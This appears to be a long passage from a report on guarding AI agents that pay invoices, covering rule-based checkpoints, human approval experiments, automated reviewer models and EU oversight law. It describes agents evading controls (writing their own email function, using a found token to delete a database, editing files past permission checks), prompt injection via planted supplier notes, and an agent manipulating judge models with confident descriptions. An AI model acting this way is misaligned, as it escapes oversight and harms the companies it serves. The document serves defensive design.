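Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy five times and tested each translation on three tasks. Two translations each succeeded in all 15 trials, matching the researchers' handwritten rules. The worst succeeded in 10 of 15. It required every customer to give an approved reason for cancelling, but under the original policy the reason matters only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The translation had passed its checks because the conversations that the researchers used to build it contained three attempts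 to cancel, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have done equally well.

The same could happen with the call-back rule. If the accounts department tests it only on fraudulent invoices, a faulty version that blocks every payment will pass. The tests also need to include genuine invoices with unchanged account details, and genuine account changes that someone has confirmed by phone.

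People also leave gaps when they write rules by hand. Both tau2-bench policies require agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the hand-written rules don't include this requirement. In the airline tasks, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of turns with tool calls when FORGE was off, and in 34.0% when it was on.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google that extends translation by having a model write new rules for every request. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so planted text in an email can't influence the rules it writes at the start. A program then enforces them. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the rules require the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that matches what it read. They would stop a payment to another company or a payment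 of an invented amount, but they wouldn't stop the agent from paying $48,200 instead of $42,800, because the higher figure is on the invoice.

Rules of this kind suit a personal assistant that might get any request. An accounts department does the same few things every day, so it can have people write the rules once and test them properly. Errors in Sapien's rules show what those people should look for. One rule specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't limit who could receive the money. Another was too strict and rejected a hotel because the user had called it "London Luxury Hotel" and the database called it "London Luxury".

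### Actions and judgements that rules don't reach

FORGE guarantees that an action its rules deny will never run, but only if every relevant action passes through the checkpoint and the facts FORGE uses are accurate. It covers the tools of several common agent frameworks and two widely used libraries for web requests. It can't check network connections that an agent's code opens in other ways. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that has a controlled email tool but avoids the control by writing its own function to send email.

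The best protection against this is to make the other routes useless. FORGE can hold a credential itself and add it to a request only after the rules allow the request. If the agent never has the password for the company's bank connection, it can't pay anyone, whatever code it writes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could do so because it found a working access token in a file.

Some tools give rules too little to test. A payment tool with separate fields for the recipient and the amount is easy to control once a format check confirms that both are present. A tool that runs any program the agent writes is much harder to control, because checking a request would require working out what the program does. Tiffany and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents narrow tools. For payments, this means a tool that can only pay approved invoices.

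Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's rules by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent, then checking whether the rules would permit any series of actions that achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, they ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote them. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and software tasks, the rules written by Gemini 3.8 Flash ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools. These figures measure what a fully compromised agent could do, so they aren't comparable with FORGE's results, which count what GPT-4o actually did.

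On each benchmark, more than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text. A rule can ensure that a summary goes to the right person, but not that the summary is faithful. Sapien can ask a language model a narrow question of this kind, although the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

### Why guard a complex system with a simple one?

Despite these limits, safety engineers have a good reason to rely on a few lines of code to control a model that understands far more about the invoice. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a system that works well from one that people have sound reasons to trust. For a serious hazard, an engineer may need to show that a failure will happen no more than once in a million uses. Testing alone can rarely show this, so engineers also rely on understanding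 how the system works, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough for this purpose.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting a simpler component that can override the AI. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays within a certain area. The AI may fly it in ways nobody can predict, but an ordinary navigation system can tell when the aircraft is about to leave the area and turn it back. The engineers then have to prove that the navigation system works, which they know how to do.

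The call-back rule works similarly. It has two conditions, so a programmer can test all four combinations in a few minutes. By contrast, showing that the agent itself is reliable would take about 150,000 runs without an error, and the same number again for each new model.

This argument is weaker for larger sets of rules. FORGE's airline policy has several dozen rules, and some depend on recognising what a customer means, such as whether the customer asked for a bag. In the faulty translation, the program missed one customer's reason for cancelling because of how the customer phrased it. An auditor can't establish that such a rule is correct by testing four combinations. The argument is strongest for a small number of rules that use reliable records, so a company should keep the rules that protect irreversible payments separate from the rest.

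The facts a rule relies on also have to be as trustworthy as the rule itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safety check in a self-driving car is no help if it relies on the same faulty picture of the road as the rest of the car. If the AI has failed to detect a pedestrian, the check will approve driving on, even if it is programmed perfectly. An accounts department's program has more reliable facts because it can read the supplier file and the call log without interpreting anything, as long as the agent can't edit them.

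Critics object that rules are brittle because they stop only the cases their authors thought of and also block sensible actions that look wrong. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" that made decisions by applying large collections of rules. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these systems declined partly because rules that were reasonable individually could contradict one another or leave gaps when combined. They also concede that simple guards can be crude. For example, a car that can only brake hard will sometimes brake for no good reason, and braking doesn't prevent every kind of accident.

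The objection is a good reason not to run a whole process on rules, but a weaker reason not to use a few rules as a final control. An expert system needed a rule for every situation because rules made every decision, whereas a guard needs only enough rules to prevent the worst outcomes and can leave the rest to the agent. A guard also works better if a more flexible safeguard acts first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which one system runs the reactor, another steps in when conditions start to drift, and the emergency shutdown acts only if both have failed. Operators can accept a disruptive shutdown because it is rare. Similarly, an agent that flags doubtful invoices early will trigger fewer refusals at the point of payment.

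Some refusals will still block legitimate payments. Suppose a supplier really has changed its bank, offices and phone number. Nobody answers the old number, so nobody can record a call-back, and the program will refuse the payment however many times the agent submits it. That refusal is correct, since a fraudster would tell the same story, but the supplier still has to be paid. A person with the authority to decide must find another way to confirm the account.

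## Does approval by a person stop harmful actions?

Many companies want a person to approve every consequential action that their agents propose, not only the payments that a rule refuses. Approval is attractive as a final control because people can ask questions that nobody wrote into a rule. But it works only if people refuse harmful requests, and in recent experiments they approved between 24% and 86% of them, depending largely on the task and on what the screen showed.

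### Forms of approval

It is easy to make an agent pause for approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes a setting that requires approval for a tool, such as one that cancels orders. When the agent requests that tool, the program records the request and pauses instead of running it. The company's application shows the request to someone, and the agent's run resumes from the same point after that person approves or rejects it. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to keep the action blocked if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

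Companies can use this pause in several ways:

| Form of approval | What the person decides | Example in an accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Each tool call, one at a time | A manager releases each payment |
| Whole plan | A list of intended steps, before any of them runs | A manager approves the month's payment run |
| Exceptions only | The requests that a rule or a model picks out | A manager sees only invoices with a new bank account |
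| Two people in turn | The same request, separately | A clerk checks a payment, then a manager releases it |

Approving a whole plan takes far fewer decisions than approving each action, but it controls the agent only if software enforces the plan. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 runs in which coding agents frequently departed from their plans. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that avoids this problem. Before the agent can use an instrument, a person must approve a card that lists the samples it may touch, its objective, its budget of injections and the method. The agent then works without further approval, while software checks every request against the card. A payment run could work the same way. If a manager approves 40 invoices with their amounts and account numbers, the payment program can refuse any other payment.

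Approving exceptions depends on whatever picks them out. If no rule notices that the account number is new, the manager never sees the invoice.

### An experiment with one dangerous command

The largest test of action-by-action approval comes from Anthropic, which published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company began replacing permission prompts with an automated reviewer of each command as the default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

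A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked on a test project rather than their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

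Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
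| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, well below their overall catch rate. This suggests that the commands the reviewer missed also looked harmless to people. Having these testers check every command the reviewer allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after seeing many harmless ones. Some of the decline may instead reflect differences between testers with long and short sessions, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions alone therefore wouldn't have made their approval a good final control.

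The setting may have made the testers careless, because none of their own files were at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The 13.6% is good evidence that people can click through technical prompts without reading them, but it's a poor estimate of what a treasurer would do with the company's money. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the automated reviewer, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions.

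Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

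### Single prompts and whole plans

In everyday use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of its plans. Nobody knows how many of the prompts or plans deserved rejection, so these rates don't prove that people check plans 13 times as carefully. Most commands are harmless, while a plan contains many details that a user might want to change, and users can reject a plan to ask for a better one. Still, the 39% rate shows that people often engage with a plan instead of approving it automatically.

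Approval by a person doesn't always stop harmful actions. Felder and colleagues cite another company's system, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. They also interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their review time or skipped the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

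Another practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. This is sensible when the work is reversible, since a bad plan does little harm if somebody catches the mistake in the code. A payment can't be corrected this way after it is made, so the person who approves a payment run has to read it carefully beforehand.

People who carefully review the code an agent writes can still approve its actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the rest. The survey can't show why, but it gives no reason to think that warning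 people about the danger is enough to make them review actions closely.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off all approval prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces many reports of damaged files to the same habit.

### Rules that postpone the decision

People who tire of approval requests could instead decide in advance what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's stated goals, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading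 private messages.

Yan compared three permission designs. In one, people approved or refused all 18 actions. In another, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. In the third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The software applied those rules.

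| Permission design | People | Overreach blocked | Average requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap from automated review is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups let most necessary actions go ahead and felt highly in control.

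The rules gave weak protection because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions back to them for approval. They approved 133 of these. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow", and "never" blocked the remaining 31. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it.

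The group with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests it saw, while the group that reviewed every action approved 40.3%. This may be partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group with rules also blocked less overreach in total, even counting automatic blocks. The reason is unclear from Yan's data. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the first 94 people.

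Under automated review, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people still approved 46.1% of them. They saw the same neutral descriptions as everyone else, so they could not see why the model had held an action back. A company that uses a model or a rule to pick out exceptions should show the approver the reason for each one.

Companies can also easily agree on an "ask" rule, which requires a person's approval, because it sounds cautious and lets them avoid deciding which actions to allow. The call-back rule for changed bank accounts is stronger because someone has to make a phone call and can't just click to approve.

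### Why the approval rates differ

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while people who reviewed actions one by one in Yan's study approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain this gap.

In Yan's study, seven of the 18 requests were overreach, so people who decided on every action faced a questionable one about every 20 seconds. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 routine ones. Yan's requests also described each action in plain words, with the amount or recipient, whereas the testers had to work out what a command would do. The testers also had a coding project to finish, while Yan's participants only had to supervise and had just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take.

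Approvals in Yan's study also weren't always mistakes. When people decided on each action individually, 88% accepted a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% accepted a public post saying that the user was travelling. A user may welcome the call even without having asked for it. No tester had a comparable reason to approve a clearly dangerous command.

Approving invoices has something in common with both tasks. Fraud is rare, so the approver will see many genuine invoices before a forged one. But a payment is easy to describe in plain words, and the approver has no authority to pay someone the company doesn't owe.

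### Three approvals of the same mistake

Adding more approvers does not always prevent errors. Citibank had three approvers when it made one of the best-known errors in banking, which did not involve AI. In August 2020, the bank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan set out the facts in a February 2021 decision.

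The easiest way to make the interest payment in Citibank's software was to enter it as a repayment of the entire loan and divert the principal to an internal account. The bank's manual explained that staff had to set three fields to divert it. A contractor's employee entered the payment and set only one of them. A colleague checked the entry, and a senior manager at Citibank approved it. All three believed that one field was enough. The software warned them that funds would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. They expected the interest to leave, so they went ahead. Staff discovered the error the next day.

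Three approvals gave little more protection than one because all three people had the same mistaken idea of how the software worked. None of them saw the $900 million about to leave the bank next to the $7.8 million of interest that was due. If they had seen the two figures together, any of them could have stopped the payment. A program that compared the figures could also have stopped it.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), an appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022, partly because the lenders had good reason to suspect a mistake. Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so full repayment was hardly plausible. The bank settled with the ten remaining lenders in December 2022, more than two years after the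 mistake, according to the case summary in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### What makes an approval informative

An approval is informative if reviewers approve harmful requests much less often than legitimate ones. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and reviewers approve a share *a* of the harmful requests and a share *b* of the legitimate ones. The harmful share of the approved actions is then 0.01*a* / (0.01*a* + 0.99*b*). If reviewers approve everything, the harmful share is still 1%, and the review has stopped no harmful actions.

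Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both approval rates. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so a reviewer can detect the problem only by finding out how the agent made the report.

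The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six malicious requests and six legitimate ones. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Harmful share after approval, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 0.60% |
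| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 0.48% |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.37% |
| The same facts, with a sentence on what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 0.28% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range that includes zero. The evidence on these two screens came from a program that recorded what the agent did, so a misleading account from the agent couldn't affect it. Hossain and colleagues also advise checking the request again if any details change after approval.

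Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The figures in the last column are probably too optimistic, because half the requests in the experiment were malicious, and people who rarely see malicious requests are likely to be less alert. Only 20 volunteers, all unpaid, used each screen.

A clearer display can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people's own checks of an agent's work exposed a hidden defect in 35 cases, but in five of them the people didn't realise what they had found. In a later round of that study, people checked about as often but did better, mainly because they chose better checks and understood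 the results.

#### Few requests

Reviewers need enough time to use the evidence. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then tires:

```
reliability = 1                                          up to the reviewer's capacity
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (requests − capacity)) after that
```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model of the reviewer to 125 test actions that a language model and some fixed rules had scored for risk. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Sending fewer actions let some dangerous ones through unchecked, but the reviewer caught more of the dangerous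 ones it did see.

As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. No people took part. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also far from the 17% that Anthropic measured early in a session. The model is still useful for seeing how an attacker could exploit fatigue. In one simulation, the attacker hid a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it sent 26%. A fraudster could try the same thing by sending an accounts department many small, unremarkable invoices before a forged one.

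A company that pays 50,000 invoices a year handles about 200 each working day. Approving all of them at 33 seconds each would take nearly two hours. If rule checks settle 95% of them, the approver can spend ten minutes on each of the remaining ten, which is long enough to telephone a supplier, and still finish slightly sooner.

#### Planted errors and suitable reviewers

A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If a reviewer misses an error, the company can give them a break, different duties or more training. For example, an accounts department could plant a fake invoice with a changed account number once a week, provided that the payment program refuses to pay it even if the reviewer approves it.

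A reviewer who catches all 50 planted invoices in a year could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors, by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures. This bound is loose, but most companies know nothing about their approvers' miss rate. The planted invoices should resemble real frauds, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't influence it. They want reviewers who know the work, take breaks and don't gain from an approval. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog, for example, has a reason to approve. Many of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper reports no trial of them with agents.

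Companies should also watch for reviewers who start deciding faster while their approval rate stays the same, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as a possible sign of fading attention. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adapt to it, for example by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it.

### Approving the invoice

Suppose the agent writes the approval request for the $48,200 invoice. It might report that the invoice is from a regular supplier, that the goods have arrived and that payment is due on Friday. All of this could be true, and a busy manager would probably approve the payment.

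A program could instead build the request from the company's records:

| Item | What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed payment | $48,200 | The agent's tool call |
| Agreed price | $42,800 | The purchase order |
| Difference | $5,400 too high | The program's calculation |
| Supplier's bank account | Differs from the account on file | The tool call and the supplier file |
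| Call-back to the supplier | None on record | The call log |

Different people need to check the price and the bank account. The buyer who negotiated the order can judge whether the contract allows a higher price for steel. Somebody in accounts has to confirm the bank details without first seeing the new account number. They ring the supplier on the phone number already on file, ask for the account number and type it in. The program then compares it with the one in the tool call. This follows the advice to record a judgement first, and it makes it almost impossible to approve without checking, because the approver has to supply a fact that isn't on the screen.

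If nobody answers the old number, the approver needs another way to reach the supplier that the email's sender doesn't control. They could write to the supplier's registered office, or ask the buyer to contact an employee of the supplier whom they have met. Two people should then examine the evidence separately before the program accepts the new account, because showing the second person only the first person's conclusion would repeat Citibank's arrangement.

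The program should also tie the approval to the exact amount and account. Otherwise the agent could get approval for $42,800 and then submit a different payment.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

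Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone systems include many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The duties were delayed partly so that technical standards would be ready first.

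Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token human gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

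Neither article is likely to govern the invoice. Paying suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 22 protects individuals, not companies. They become relevant if the same company uses an agent to refuse credit to customers or reject job applicants.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws such as the AI Act require an overseer to be present but don't ensure that the overseer can do the job. This is slightly unfair to the Act, which mentions automation bias and requires training. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a trained person with a working stop button might still refuse only one dangerous request in seven.

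Htin also warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. A clerk who has to approve 200 invoices a day is in a similar position. If one of them is forged, the log will record who approved it but not how little time they had to read it.

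## Can a second model do the checking instead?

A second language model could read all 200 of a day's invoices without getting tired or skimming. The company could have this reviewer model check every payment the agent proposes and stop the ones that look wrong. This is the main alternative to safeguards that use no model, because a reviewer model can assess situations that no rule covers. It can also outperform people, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did by a wide margin in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

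A second model also offers a kind of separation of duties. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's version of such a reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle, so a separate model should decide whether to approve its actions. But separating duties between two clerks works because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and this may not be true of two models.

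### How Anthropic's reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of the reviewer in the company's coding agent. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed permissions apply first. Tools that can only read go ahead without review, and so do edits to files inside the project folder.
2. A fast pass covers everything else. The reviewer model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
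3. A slow pass rechecks only what the fast pass flagged. The same model looks at the same material again but reasons before it decides.
4. If the reviewer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a person.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two older judge models overestimated the success rate of an agent that described its work in confident, manipulative terms by about 20 percentage points.

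Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's tools, such as the text of a web page, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The reviewer got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic left both kinds of text in. When it removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed less overreach but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published these results for the two passes:

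| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The harmless actions came from the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff, and the 52 cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

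The slow pass releases most of what the fast pass flagged, including some dangerous actions, which makes the reviewer less annoying but also less safe. Programmers who run hundreds of commands a day may want that trade, but an accounts department might not. If the fast pass had the same error rates on invoices, it would wrongly flag about 17 of the 200 that arrive each day, few enough for a person to look at.

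In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent would then overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer would accept the request as permission, although it didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. The manager's request to "clear the backlog before month end" poses the same problem, because a reviewer could read it as permission to pay into a new account.

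Automated review also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from mid-2026. Serious unrequested harm, meaning a severity of at least 7 out of 10, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

These percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions. The flagging could also distort the comparison. For example, if a blocked attempt was enough to get a session flagged, every block by the reviewer would add a harmless session to the total and lower the 2.4%.

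OpenAI's reviewer has a similar record. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. They warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

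How much a reviewer adds depends on the agent. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the sandbox and reviewer. Three Claude models resisted nearly all attacks on their own. Only 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's reviewer, and none succeeded with it.

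Anthropic advises that people still review high-stakes changes. It describes using its reviewer as a large improvement for users who had turned off all approval, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action.

### Limits that nobody stated

Reviewers do much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests such as cancelling "my stale job", in settings that contained both permitted and forbidden targets. Of the 142 actions that went beyond the request, 115 (81%) went through. The reviewer did not check 51 of these. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the underlying file instead, and the fixed permissions allowed such edits without review. The reviewer checked the other 91 of the 142 actions and allowed 64 (70%).

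This is consistent with the 17%, which came from accidents in ordinary work, because Ji and colleagues designed their requests to be ambiguous. A later study of the same 128 tasks, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains most of the failures. It tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which approved between 54% and 93% of the 143 out-of-scope actions. But 132 of those actions broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that colleagues' files had to stay.

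The researchers then added the missing limit to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed, limit unstated | Missed, limit stated | False blocks, limit unstated | False blocks, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Switching to a stronger reviewer model did not make up for the missing sentence. The Codex reviewer missed 82 of 84 actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's reviewer missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's reviewer missed one of 24 instead of 10, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the slow pass called it, and Claude Code blocks an action when that happens. As a result, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

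Other research supports stating limits clearly. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), adding examples to the policy raised detection rates from 79–89% to 96–99% for 11 of the 12 models tested, with fewer false alarms.

Facts about the target also help, once the limit is clear. In a test of ten model settings, Yang and colleagues found that stating the limit cut misses from 58% to 9%, and that also showing the reviewer the agent's tool results cut them to 2%. Without the stated limit, the tool results didn't help. This points to a drawback of Anthropic's design, because a reviewer that sees only a command to cancel job 4812 can't tell whose job it is. A program could supply such facts from a trusted record, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read text from outsiders.

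A reviewer model may approve an action even after rating it as poorly authorised. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A company can prevent this by having the model only rate each action and having a program refuse any action rated as poorly authorised.

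Yang and colleagues took their added limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which a company's own instructions may not be. The limits also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated. This is much better than the agents' results with the refund policy in the study by Stettler and colleagues, probably because staying within a list of permitted targets is easier than following several steps in order.

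For payments, a company that can state a limit precisely can often have a program enforce it instead of a second model. For example, a program can check the rule "Pay only into accounts in the supplier file". The rule "Accept a price rise only if the contract allows it" requires judgement, because somebody has to interpret the contract.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the agent makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built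 them.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

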